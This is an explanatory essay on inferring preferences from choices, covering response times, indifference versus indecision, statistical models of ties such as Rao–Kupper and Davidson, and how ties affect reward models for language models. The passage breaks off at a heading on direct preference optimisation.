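Reading two chatbot answers can take far longer than deciding between them. Suppose Nadia takes 2 seconds to decide when one answer is clearly better and 8 seconds when they are close. If each answer is 300 words long and she reads 240 words per minute, reading both takes her about 150 seconds. A 10% variation in her reading speed changes the total by about 15 seconds, more than twice the 6-second difference we want to detect. Longer answers would also look closer in value because they take longer to read.

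Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat the time people need to take in a pair of images as constant, but that with language this time may depend on the text. Their training objective tolerates small errors in an estimate of this time. But reading and deciding may not be separate stages. For example, an annotator who finds a serious mistake in the first paragraph may decide at once and skim the rest.

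The clearest evidence comes from Kaufmann and colleagues, whose method ranks each annotator's own choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger score differences. It makes weaker assumptions because it doesn't use a drift-diffusion model or compare fast annotators with slow ones. In experiments with simulated response times, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% of the data.

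The method did not work with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared answers from language models. This may be because the annotators also had to rate the strength of their preferences and justify them, so the recorded times covered more than the choice. Measuring strength by how far four annotators agreed about each pair worked better, raising accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry model. The annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

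So far there is little evidence that response times help with long answers. Better data would be easy to collect, since a program can record when an annotator clicks, but Echenique and colleagues say the standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times. Even with good data, if an annotator habitually picks the longer answer without much thought, she will choose quickly, and all these methods will treat her habit as a strong preference.

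### Fixing the scale, or doing without it

Some recent reward models estimate an average score r and a spread s for every answer, so that they can represent disagreement. This is Thurstone's model with a different amount of variation for each option:

P(A over B) = Φ((r(A) - r(B))/√(s(A)² + s(B)²)).

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons can't fully determine both r and s. Doubling every average and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as does adding a constant to every average. The unit and zero point are therefore arbitrary, as in Debreu's result. This doesn't affect choices between gambles, but it does prevent an observer from judging whether an answer is good enough to use.

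The researchers solve this with two *anchors*, fixed thresholds such as "acceptable" and "good". How often an answer exceeds each threshold gives us two equations for its two unknowns, the average and the spread (standard deviation). Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer is at least acceptable 84% of the time and good 50% of the time. On a normal curve, half the values lie above the average, so the average is 1. About 84% lie above the point one standard deviation below the average. That point is 0, so the standard deviation is also 1.

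The method improved reward models on four datasets in which annotators often disagreed. However, the datasets had no labels for acceptability, so the researchers generated them with other reward models and with language models acting as judges. The resulting scale therefore depends partly on those models' scores. If people had supplied the labels, the scale would depend on them agreeing about what "acceptable" means.

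A developer can also do without a scale. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) trains a system without estimating utilities or knowing the link function. The algorithm makes a small random change to the system, collects several comparisons between the old and new versions, and takes a majority vote. If the new version wins, the algorithm moves the system in the direction of the change, and otherwise in the opposite direction. It uses only the sign of the difference between the two versions. The link function can be any smooth curve that rises with the difference, treats the two sides symmetrically and isn't flat at zero.

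However, a majority vote on single outputs can still pick the wrong version. If the new version is better by 1 in 60% of cases and worse by 2 in the other 40%, it may win the vote although it is worse on average. Zhang and Ying therefore ask for comparisons between whole batches of outputs. In a batch of 100 such cases, the old version has the higher average about 91% of the time. But people may find it hard to judge the average quality of 100 outputs, and smaller batches may not reveal which version is better when the versions differ only slightly.

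## Can choices show indifference, and tell it from indecision?

A single forced choice between two gift cards doesn't show whether Nadia prefers the card she picked, likes both equally or can't compare them. To detect indifference, an observer has to change the question or repeat it, for example by adding a small payment to one card, letting her select both, or asking her again later.

### Three ways to detect indifference

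Suppose the cards are for a bookshop and a café, and Nadia picks the bookshop. We then offer her the same choice with 10 cents added to the café card. If she is indifferent between the two cards, the 10 cents makes the café card the better option, so she takes it. If we move the 10 cents to the bookshop card, she takes that one instead.

For this to work, Nadia has to care about 10 cents, and the payment must not change how she sees the cards. Even then, we can't distinguish indifference from a preference worth less than 10 cents. Smaller payments let us detect weaker preferences, but at some point she will stop caring about them. She might also be undecided and use the payment as a tiebreaker.

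Payments also work only if the person receives the option she picks, which is a problem for AI training. An annotator doesn't keep the chatbot answer she chooses, so even one cent for choosing answer B would be a reason to choose it, however bad it was. We would have to improve the answer itself instead, for example by correcting a typo.

If Nadia can select both cards, she can express indifference directly, provided she selects all of her best options and nothing else. But she might also select both because she can't decide.

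Repeating a question to detect indifference assumes that people vary their choices when they are indifferent and stick to them when they have a strict preference. Neither always happens. One person's answers can also split evenly because of inattention, and a group's because its members disagree.

### Selecting as many as you like

In his gift-card experiment, Gerasimou used payments to encourage people to select all of their best options and no others. The six options were each a pair of £10 cards for supermarkets, coffee shops, a bookshop or restaurants. Each of the 50 menus showed two, three or four of these options.

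Each participant started with £2.40. At the end, a random draw picked one menu for each participant. If she had selected everything on it, she received one of the options at random and kept her £2.40. If she had selected only some of the options, she then chose one from the whole menu. She kept the £2.40 if she had selected that option earlier, but only £1.20 if she hadn't.

When a menu has two options, these rules discourage false reports of indifference. If Nadia prefers A to B but selects both, she has a 50% chance of getting B. If she is indifferent, she does equally well by selecting one or both, so she may select just one, and her choice won't reveal her indifference.

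The rules are weaker on longer menus. Suppose Nadia likes A best, then B, then C. She can select A and B, choose A at the end and still keep the full £2.40. In a later version of the paper, Gerasimou acknowledges this possibility but notes that selecting extra options takes time and effort. An undecided person may still find the effort worthwhile, because selecting both A and B lets her change her mind between them later without losing £1.20. Selecting two options may therefore indicate indecision rather than indifference.

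Gerasimou measured consistency with the Houtman–Maks count, the smallest number of choices that must be deleted for the rest to fit a ranking, and he allowed ties in the ranking. He classed participants' choices as close to a ranking if he had to delete at most 15 of the 50, and 100 of the 138 participants (72%) met this limit. The limit is lenient, but none of his 10,000 simulated random choosers needed fewer than 25 deletions. With a limit of five, 34% of participants would have passed, and only 4% were perfectly consistent.

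Of the 100 people who passed, 83% had rankings that included an indifference, and the average across all 100 was 3.3 indifferent pairs out of a possible 15. Some of these may not be real indifferences. People who selected more options per menu tended to be less consistent, as we would expect if some of them selected several because they didn't know what they wanted.

### Letting people postpone the choice

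An undecided person may prefer not to choose yet. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, repeat a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop and bought neither because he couldn't choose between them. He would happily have bought either one if the shop hadn't stocked the other. If he had been indifferent, he could have picked one at random.

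The researchers tested this idea with menus of up to five headsets. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, while another could answer "I'm not choosing now". One in four people won a headset from a randomly drawn menu. A winner who had postponed choosing from that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Changing an earlier choice cost £4 or £6. The people who could postpone were generally more consistent in the choices they made. Those who sometimes postponed also had higher scores on an indecisiveness questionnaire than those who never did.

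People may pay to postpone a choice because they want to learn more, so postponing doesn't prove indecision. In the first experiment, participants could try the headsets before making their final choice. The second experiment removed this opportunity, so wanting information is a less likely explanation there. Costa-Gomes and colleagues mention Amartya Sen's distinction between *tentative* incompleteness, which comes from limited information, and *assertive* incompleteness, which comes from an unresolved conflict between values and would remain even with more information.

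Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, combined multiple selection with postponement. He kept the original group of 138 and added 135 people who could also postpone a choice at a small expected cost. He then compared each person's 50 decisions with three models:

- A *utility maximiser* has a complete ranking and selects the best options.
- A person with incomplete preferences may select every option that nothing else on the menu beats.
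- She may instead select only options that are at least as good as everything else on the menu, and postpone if there are none.

One of these models fitted about 55% of people well. Utility maximisation was the best explanation for 33%, and one of the two models with incomplete preferences was best for 22%. The 33% is much lower than the earlier 72% mainly because Gerasimou used a stricter limit, equivalent to five mistaken decisions instead of 15. A partly correct selection now counted as a partial mistake. When utility maximisation tied with another model, he counted the person as a utility maximiser, so 22% may understate how common incomplete preferences were.

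The results for menus of two suggest where indecision hides when people can't postpone. The percentages come from Gerasimou's earlier draft.

| Response on a menu of two | Postponing not allowed | Postponing allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected one option | 83.8% | 74.5% |
| Selected both | 16.2% | 13.5% |
| Postponed | not possible | 12.0% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, about three quarters of the postponed choices would have appeared as ordinary single picks in the original group, and the rest as "both". Looking for indecision only among ties would therefore miss most of it.

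The people who could postpone were also more consistent. Of these people, 13% had no inconsistencies among the choices they made, compared with 4% of the original group. Postponing removes some choices that could contradict others, but this alone doesn't explain the difference, because simulated people who postponed at the same menus and otherwise chose at random were almost never perfectly consistent.

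Allowing for indecision makes a theory of choice harder to test. Someone who can't rank any of the options could pick anything from any menu, so complete indecision fits any set of forced choices, just as complete indifference does. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that testing for incomplete preferences is computationally hard and may even require infinite data. Gerasimou could check every possibility because he had only six options, which allow 4,683 complete rankings with ties, or 209,527 preference relations if some pairs may be unranked. With seven options, the second number would exceed nine million.

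### Comparing both options with a third

We may be able to distinguish indifference from indecision even if people can't postpone a choice. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, proposed a way to do this from choices alone. If a person finds two options equally good, both should compare the same way with every third option. This need not hold if the person can't rank the two.

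Suppose Nadia selects both B and C when we offer them together. She selects only B when we offer B with a third answer, D, but selects both C and D when we offer those two. If B and C were equally good to her, then C would be at least as good as B, which is strictly better than D. By transitivity, C would also be strictly better than D, and she would have selected C alone. So if her preferences are transitive, she must be undecided between B and C rather than indifferent.

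A third option can show that a person is not indifferent between two others, but no number of further options can prove that they are. Nadia might be undecided between B and C, and the other options on our list won't reveal it if each is clearly better or clearly worse than both. With only two options, there is nothing to compare them with. Gerasimou's experiment usually had enough options to make the test possible. Of the 23 people who best fitted the model in which a person selects every unbeaten option, 16 had preferences for which Eliaz and Ok's distinction could work.

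A useful third option is a slightly improved version of one of the original two. Suppose Tom has no preference between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea. We add €5 to the mountain trip. He prefers the mountains with €5 to the mountains alone, so if he were indifferent between the original trips, he would also have to prefer the mountains with €5 to the sea. If he still can't decide between those two, he wasn't indifferent. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*.

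We can also measure how undecided he is by changing the payment. Suppose he reliably chooses the mountains only if we add at least €120 to that trip, and reliably chooses the sea only if we add at least €80 to that one. He is then undecided over a €200 range. An indifferent person would have no such range, because he would choose whichever trip we added money to. Someone who simply likes the mountains €20 more would have no such range either, because he would switch to the sea as soon as we added more than €20 to it.

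Some researchers have asked people to report the range of payments over which they are unsure what to choose. In one method that Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe, people see a gamble next to a rising list of certain payments and mark the payments for which they are unsure. They then give their best estimate of the point where they would switch from the gamble to the payment. The reward depends only on this estimate, so they have no financial reason to report the range accurately.

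If Tom's preferences are complete, his lack of preference must be indifference, and not being swayed by €5 violates transitivity. If they are incomplete, there is no contradiction, and he can choose any trip that isn't worse than another. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) conclude that such arguments need not threaten the possibility of rational choice, and arguably do so only if the preferences are complete.

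Incomplete preferences can still cost Tom money. He could swap the mountain trip plus €5 for the sea trip, and later swap the sea trip for the mountain trip without the €5. He never accepts a trip he ranks below the one he gives up, but he ends up €5 poorer. He can avoid this by remembering what he had before and refusing anything worse.

### What repeated choices can rule out

The people in these examples answer each question only once. If we repeat the questions, we can see which options a person sometimes picks and which she never picks. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, use this to define when indifference could explain all the variation in someone's choices. There must be a complete and transitive preference relation such that, on every menu, she sometimes picks each of the best options and never picks any other.

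Under the rule for pairs, a person strictly prefers A to B if she always picks A, and is indifferent if she picks each at least occasionally. Ok and Tserenjigmid illustrate this with three examples, shown here with options A, B and C.

| | A over B | A over C | B over C | Could indifference explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| 99-to-1 split | 99% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
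| Indecision | 50% | 50% | 100% | No |

With the even split, it seems natural to say she is indifferent between A and B and likes C least. The 99-to-1 split passes the same test, because the test doesn't depend on how often she picks B, as long as she sometimes does. She could be indifferent with a strong habit of picking A, but Ok and Tserenjigmid find it more plausible that she strictly prefers A and occasionally picks B by mistake or in an unusual mood. They therefore treat passing the test as necessary for indifference, but not sufficient.

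The third pattern fails. She sometimes picks C over A and sometimes picks A over B, so if indifference explained the variation, C would be at least as good as B, but she never picks C over B. She can rank B above C but can't rank A against either of them. Tom's trips have the same structure, with A as the sea, B as the mountains with €5 and C as the mountains without it.

This conclusion holds only if she never picks C over B. If she slips and does so even once, she has picked each option over each of the others at least once, so complete indifference explains all her choices and the pattern passes the test. An observer can ignore rare choices, but then has to choose a cutoff for what counts as rare. It is also hard to establish that she never picks C over B. To be 95% confident that she does so less than 1% of the time, we need about 300 rounds without a single such choice.

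The Bradley–Terry model has the same problem. It gives every option some chance of winning, however far apart the scores are, so complete indifference always passes the test. Ok and Tserenjigmid also consider people who have a ranking but sometimes experiment with a worse option, choosing lower-ranked options less often. They show that the Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to menus of more than two options, fits this behavior too. So even if someone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, we can't tell whether she has a full ranking or no strict preferences without an assumption about why her choices vary.

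### Differences too small to notice

Someone may also report no preference because she can't tell two options apart. In 1956, Duncan Luce illustrated this with 401 cups of coffee and a person who prefers one cube of sugar to five. The first cup contains one cube, and each of the others contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she has no preference in any of the 400 neighbouring pairs. If "no preference" were transitive, she would also have no preference between the first cup and the last, but she prefers the first.

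Luce's solution was to assume that people notice a difference in utility only if it exceeds some threshold δ:

x is preferred to y if and only if u(x) - u(y) > δ.

A preference of this kind is a *semiorder*. Suppose the coffee drinker prefers less sugar but notices only differences of more than half a cube. She has no preference between 1 and 1.4 cubes, or between 1.4 and 1.8, but she prefers 1 to 1.8, so her lack of preference is not transitive. Her strict preferences are still transitive, because two differences that each exceed the threshold add up to one that does too. Statistical models of ties often use a similar threshold.

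Thresholds complicate Eliaz and Ok's test. The coffee drinker can't tell 1.5 cubes of sugar from 1.51. She has no preference between 1 cube and 1.5, because the difference is exactly half a cube, but she prefers 1 to 1.51. The test correctly shows that the 1.5-cube and 1.51-cube cups aren't equally good for her. But because she can't taste the difference between them, she isn't undecided in the ordinary sense of being torn between competing considerations.

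Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore use a stricter definition of indifference for people with thresholds. The difference between the two options must be unnoticeable, and any third option noticeably different from one must also be noticeably different from the other. The cups with 1.5 and 1.51 cubes meet only the first condition.

The small-improvement argument has the same weakness, but we can strengthen it by using two improvements instead of one. Suppose Tom prefers the mountains with €5 to the mountains alone, and the mountains with €10 to the mountains with €5. If his threshold is fixed at δ, each step must exceed δ, so the mountains with €10 are more than 2δ better than the mountains alone. The sea can't be within δ of both, so he must prefer the mountains with €10 to the sea, or the sea to the mountains alone. If he has neither preference, a fixed threshold can't explain his choices, and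 he may well be undecided.

But the threshold might vary from pair to pair. A €5 difference is easy to notice when two trips are otherwise identical, and much harder when one is in the mountains and the other is by the sea. Nadia's typo raised the same problem for choice frequencies. If the threshold can be different for every pair, it can explain everything that indecision can, and we need other evidence to separate them. We could see whether Tom would pay to postpone the decision. He might if he is torn, but he has little reason to if he sees no difference.

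### People who switch on purpose

Repeated choices are also hard to interpret because people may vary their answers deliberately. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) asked people the same questions several times. In one part of their study, the repetitions came in a row, and people knew this in advance. A large majority still gave different answers to the same question at least once. Forgetting and slow changes in taste are unlikely to explain this, because the repetitions were so close together.

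Costa-Gomes and colleagues point out that participants were also often willing to pay a small cost to have their choice made at random. Indifference alone doesn't explain this. If Tom values gambles at their expected utility and is indifferent between A and B, a coin flip between them is exactly as good as either, so he has no reason to pay for one. He also has no reason to pay if he prefers A, because the flip is then worse than A.

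But some people may prefer a mixture to either option alone. Suppose Tom answers the same question four times and knows that one randomly drawn round will count. By picking A twice and B twice, he gives himself an even chance of each. He might do this even if he would choose A in a single round, in which case his even split would hide a strict preference for A.

*Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) reports a two-part experiment designed to find out which of three explanations for why people mix options is most important. People may genuinely like mixtures, they may have strict preferences but choose with some noise, or they may be uncertain about their own preferences. Fewer than 15% of the observations were consistent with convex preferences, the kind that would make people like mixtures. This suggests that liking mixtures isn't the main reason people mix, although it may matter for some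 of them.

The order of the answers sometimes reveals deliberate switching. If Tom's answers are independent and he has the same chance of picking A in every round, two successive answers differ with a probability of at most 50%. If he instead alternates perfectly between A and B over 20 rounds, successive answers always differ. He still picks each option ten times, so an observer who looks only at the frequencies would miss the pattern.

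People may also switch because they are still working out what they want. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, designed an experiment to separate this from indifference. They repeatedly showed people the same 15 menus of lotteries without feedback. If people learn their preferences, their later choices should fit a strict ranking better than their earlier ones. If they are indifferent, they can keep switching, but only between options tied for best.

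Gerasimou's gift-card experiment provides some evidence of learning, even though nobody saw the same menu twice before the final choice. He fitted his models separately to the first 25 decisions and the last 25. Of the 74 well-explained people who could postpone, 17 best fitted a model with incomplete preferences at first and utility maximisation later, while eight changed in the reverse direction. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since 25 decisions is a small sample. But they suggest that some indecision is temporary, and that an observer who pools early and late answers may mistake it for a lasting feature of someone's preferences.

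### What each pattern rules out

The table assumes that the person's underlying preferences are transitive and that she chooses in line with them, apart from the slips listed in it. A+ is a slightly improved version of A, and A++ is a further improvement. Datasets of chatbot comparisons usually contain only single picks, sometimes with ties, so they rule out very little about any one pair.

| What we observe | What it rules out | What remains possible |
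|---|---|---|
| She picks B over C once | A strict preference for C | A strict preference for B, indifference, indecision |
| She takes whichever of B and C has 10 cents added | A preference worth more than 10 cents | Indifference, a weaker preference, indecision with the payment as a tiebreaker |
| She selects both B and C | A noticeable strict preference between them | Indifference, indecision, an unnoticed difference |
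| She picks B in some rounds and C in others | A strict preference that she always follows | Indifference, indecision, slips, deliberate switching |
| She has no preference between B and C, but prefers only B to D | Indifference between B and C | Indecision, an unnoticed difference |
| She prefers A++ to A+ and A+ to A, but has no preference between B and any of them | Indifference between B and all three, a fixed threshold | Indecision, a threshold that varies between pairs |
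| She pays to postpone choosing between B and C | Indifference, unless she expects to learn something | Indecision, a wish for more information |
| She pays for a coin flip between B and C | Valuing gambles at their expected utility | A liking for mixtures, uncertainty about her own preferences |

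## How do statistical models assign a probability to a tie?

A tie can mean indifference, indecision or an unnoticed difference. Most statistical models of ties do not distinguish between these causes. They predict how often a tie occurs from how far apart the two options' scores are, so an observer can estimate the scores from ties as well as picks.

Let a and b be the strengths of answers A and B, where an answer's strength is the exponential of its score. In the Bradley–Terry model, which does not allow ties, the odds of A beating B are a/b.

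### A threshold on a noisy difference

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added ties to the Bradley–Terry model in 1967. Hunter (2004) explains in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* that their model fits a judge who estimates the difference between two scores with some error and declares a tie if the estimate is too close to zero.

Call the cutoff η and the error e. With the noise that gives the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that e exceeds any number x is 1/(1 + exp(x)). Nadia picks A if ln a - ln b + e is greater than η, so

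P(A wins) = 1/(1 + exp(η - ln a + ln b)) = a/(a + θb), where θ = exp(η).

By the same reasoning, B wins with probability b/(b + θa). The remaining probability goes to a tie. If θ is 1, the cutoff is zero and the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

If a = 2, b = 1 and θ = 2, A wins with probability 2/4 = 0.50, B wins with probability 1/5 = 0.20, and they tie with probability 0.30. A wins half the time because its lead (ln 2) equals the cutoff. Without the noise, this would be Luce's semiorder, and the two answers would always tie.

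W. A. Glenn and H. A. David had published the same idea in 1960 with normally distributed noise, as an extension of Thurstone's model. If τ is the cutoff, measured in units of the noise, then

P(A wins) = Φ(u(A) - u(B) - τ), and P(B wins) = Φ(u(B) - u(A) - τ).

According to the 1959 thesis that sets out this method, *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments*, earlier methods either ignored ties or divided them between the two options, equally or at random.

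Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, fits the normal version to the answers of 303 economics students in Vienna, who compared six universities in pairs as places to spend a semester abroad. London's estimated utility is 0.998, Paris's is 0.566 and the cutoff is 0.153. The model therefore predicts that 61% prefer London, 28% prefer Paris and 11% have no preference. The actual figures were 61%, 30% and 9%.

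### Ties that leave the odds unchanged

In the Rao–Kupper example, A wins 2.5 times as often as B although it is only twice as strong. Roger Davidson proposed a model in 1970 that avoids this. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain, he started from Luce's *choice axiom*, which requires A's wins and B's wins to stay in the ratio a to b. He then made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which gives

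A wins : B wins : tie = a : b : ν√(ab).

The geometric mean √(ab) is a natural choice because its logarithm lies halfway between log a and log b. The parameter ν controls how common ties are. With a = 2, b = 1 and ν = 1, the values of a, b and ν√(ab) are 2, 1 and about 1.41. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.45 that the first item wins, 0.23 that the second wins and 0.32 that they tie.

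Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, note that two equally strong options tie with probability ν/(2 + ν) in the Davidson model. In the Rao–Kupper model, this probability is (θ - 1)/(θ + 1). Both probabilities equal one third when ν = 1 and θ = 2, so these values describe people who are about equally willing to declare a tie.

### Should we drop ties or count them as half a win?

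Many analysts keep the Bradley–Terry model and either drop the ties or count each one as half a win for both options. The table shows the odds each method would give with unlimited data if A were twice as strong as B.

| How ties arise | True odds | Ties dropped | Ties counted as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | 2 | 2.50 | 1.86 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.59 |

When answer A is stronger than answer B, dropping ties doesn't distort A's lead in the Davidson model, because the ratio of A's wins to B's wins is the same as it would be without ties. In the Rao–Kupper model, dropping ties exaggerates A's lead. B's wins tend to be narrower, so the cutoff turns a larger share of them into ties. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer makes A's lead look too small in both models.

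Counting a tie as half a win for each option is exactly right under a different assumption. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) scores a pick for A as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a pick for B as 0, and assumes that the average score equals the share of the population that thinks A is better. If two thirds of the population think A is better and 30% of answers are ties, about 52% of answers must be picks for A and 18% picks for B. Adding half of the ties to each gives 67% for A and 33% for B, which recovers the population's odds of 2 to 1.

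We can't tell from a single pair which model is right. Suppose 50% of the answers favour A, 20% favour B and 30% are ties. The Rao–Kupper model fits these figures exactly with odds of 2 and θ = 2, and the Davidson model does so with odds of 2.5 and ν ≈ 0.95.

Comparing more pairs helps us tell the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models apart, as long as the tie parameter is the same for every pair. If B and C have the same record as A and B, the Rao–Kupper model predicts that 67% of comparisons between A and C will favour A, 11% will favour C and 22% will be ties. The Davidson model predicts 65%, 10% and 25%. These predictions are so close that we would need roughly 2,000 comparisons of A and C to distinguish the models.

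Removing the tie option doesn't necessarily avoid the bias that comes from counting ties as half-wins. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) assumes that people follow the Rao–Kupper model and, if forced to choose, pick at random when they would otherwise have declared a tie. Under these assumptions, forced choices produce the same bias. With θ = 2, the estimated difference in scores is too small by up to 0.22, which matters most when the answers are close.

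But people may not pick at random. If Nadia has a faint impression that A is better, she might call it a tie if allowed to, but choose A if forced to pick. If she always follows her impression, however faint, her forced choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly and give the correct odds of 2. So the accuracy of odds estimated from forced choices depends on whether people still have some useful information when they say two answers are equal.

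### What ties add

Ties are evidence that two options are close in strength. In both models, the probability of a tie is highest when the options are equally strong and falls as the difference between them grows.

| Odds of A over B | Rao–Kupper tie rate, θ = 2 | Davidson tie rate, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% |
| 10 | 12% | 22% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 9% |

The tie rate is the same whichever option is better, and it hardly changes while the gap is small. It is more useful for estimating large gaps, where the weaker option rarely wins. Suppose A beats B nine times, ties once and never loses. If we drop the tie, the best-fitting gap is infinite. If we keep it and know from other pairs that θ is 2, the Rao–Kupper model gives a gap of 2.9. The Davidson model with ν = 1 gives 4.8, because it assigns ties a fairly high probability even when the gap is large.

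*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. As expected, among pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the tie rate fell as the margin of victory grew, with a correlation of -0.575. The median tie rate among closely matched pairs was 21.1%. Dropping ties made chatbots look easier to tell apart than they were, but even without ties, it would take thousands of votes to separate the closest ones.

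### Fitting and testing the models

Researchers usually fit these models as they fit the Bradley–Terry model, but estimate the tie parameter along with the strengths. Hunter gives algorithms that improve the fit at every step, and proves that both models have a unique best fit if the data satisfy Ford's condition and include at least one tie. If the data include no ties, the tie parameter goes to its lower limit and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

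At the best fit of the Davidson model, each option's expected number of wins plus half its expected ties equals the observed number. Firth and colleagues point out that, if every pair is compared equally often, the estimated strengths therefore have the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of ν. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores with each tie counted as half a win also gives this order, but it shrinks the gaps between options. For example, if ν is 2, so that equal options tie half the time, every gap is exactly half its true size.

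We can test a model by comparing the wins, losses and ties it predicts for each pair with the observed numbers. Wong (1960), in *A Comparison of Two Scaling Procedures in Paired-Comparison Experiments Involving Ties*, did this for the Glenn–David model in 12 experiments with colours and four with food products. The test rejects a correct model about one time in ten, so we would expect one or two failures in 16 experiments even if the model were correct. It failed in seven. A plausible reason is that the model uses a single cutoff for all people and pairs, but the results don't show which assumption was wrong.

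### When one threshold isn't enough

Assuming a common threshold biases the estimated strengths if some annotators are more cautious than others. Suppose A is four times as strong as B for both Nadia and Tom. Nadia is cautious, with θ = 4, so she picks A 50% of the time, picks B 6% of the time and otherwise declares a tie. Tom never declares a tie, so he picks A 80% of the time. If we fit the Rao–Kupper model to each person's choices separately but assume θ = 2 for both, we estimate that A is 2.5 times as strong as B for Nadia and 6.6 times as strong for Tom. The estimate is too low for Nadia because she declares more ties than θ = 2 predicts, and too high for Tom because he declares fewer.

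If Nadia and Tom each answer many questions about the same pairs, we can estimate their thresholds separately. This is harder when they judge different pairs, because closer pairs could also explain why Nadia declared more ties. Assigning pairs at random makes that explanation less likely. Thresholds can differ greatly between people, as the study of aesthetic judgments mentioned earlier showed.

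Some pairs also produce more ties than others with a similar gap. In the university data, the Glenn–David model predicts that about 12% of students have no preference between Milan and St. Gallen, and about 12% between Milan and Barcelona. The actual figures were 9% and 22%. With 303 students per pair, chance is very unlikely to explain the second figure. Students may have found Milan and Barcelona more alike, or harder to compare, but their answers don't show which.

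### Letting the threshold vary

Cattelan describes models that address both problems. Ulf Böckenholt let the threshold depend on characteristics of the person, plus a random term for individual differences. Robert Henery, who modelled chess results, let the threshold depend on the two players.

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) combines the judgments of several language models that act as judges. Its version for pairwise comparisons gives each judge its own tie threshold and its own *discrimination*, which measures how strongly the judge's answers respond to differences in quality. Having both parameters lets the method treat a cautious judge, which often declares a tie but is usually right when it picks a side, differently from an unreliable one, which may pick a side every time and often be wrong.

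In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models with a single tie parameter had errors of more than 10% on ties in Chatbot Arena data. A separate threshold for every pair would fit much better, but 150 chatbots form 11,175 pairs, and many of those thresholds would mostly reflect noise. They therefore gave each chatbot a few parameters and built each pair's threshold from those of its two chatbots, which reduced the errors on ties about a hundredfold. Some improvement was inevitable because a model with more parameters can fit the data more closely, so a better test is how well the model predicts new votes.

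Flexible thresholds can also stop us from learning about strength from ties. If every pair in the Davidson model has its own ν, the model can match any tie rate whatever the gap between the options, so the strength estimates are the same as if we had dropped the ties. We can learn from ties only if we assume that different pairs or people have something in common.

The threshold measures how readily someone declares a tie, but even a good estimate of it doesn't explain why they do so, because both indecision and a failure to notice small differences can raise it.

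### Finer scales

The same models work for scales with answers such as "slightly better" and "much better". A threshold model only needs more cutoffs, so that a small perceived lead gives a tie, a larger one gives "slightly better", and a still larger one gives "much better".

*Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) uses an experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon. For each pair, they could report no preference or a mild, moderate or strong preference for either ribbon. Agresti fitted extensions of the Rao–Kupper, Glenn–David and Davidson models to this seven-point scale. All three fitted well and ranked the ribbons in the same order, so these data give little reason to prefer one model to another. Because the same 30 people judged every pair, the usual measures of uncertainty are unreliable.

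In the extended Davidson model, the odds that the better item is preferred grow by the same factor with each step up in strength of preference. Among mild preferences between the best and worst ribbons, the estimated odds that the best one was preferred were 3.4. For moderate preferences they were 3.4 squared, or about 11.5, and for strong preferences 3.4 cubed, or about 39. The model assumes that the steps between neighbouring answers are equally large. When Agresti estimated the sizes of the steps instead, the odds became 8.1, 12.4 and 25.9, but the fit was not significantly better.

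The numerical value of "slightly better" depends partly on the model. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest fixing it by instructing annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer, but annotators then have to predict other people's preferences as well as report their own.

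## What happens when tied comparisons are used to train language models?

Developers have mostly kept ties out of their training data. Christiano and colleagues were an early exception in 2017, when they counted a judgement that two video clips were equally good as half a vote for each. Since then, developers have typically instructed annotators not to declare ties, as Chen and colleagues note. When Chen's team ran its first experiments in 2024, it knew of no large preference dataset in which people had labelled ties.

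Developers also drop close pairs after collecting them. For Llama 3 (2024), Meta kept the pairs in which annotators called one answer "better" or "significantly better" and discarded those with similar answers. For Qwen2, released the same year, Alibaba generated several answers to each prompt and used a reward model to select the best and the worst. Chen and colleagues still describe discarding ties as common practice in the final 2025 version of their paper.

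A model trained without ties can give very different scores to equally good answers. Chen and colleagues trained a translation model only on pairs with a clear winner, then tested it on new pairs of translations that were nearly equal in quality. For most of these pairs, its scores implied a probability close to 0% or 100% that one translation was better.

### Adding ties to direct preference optimisation

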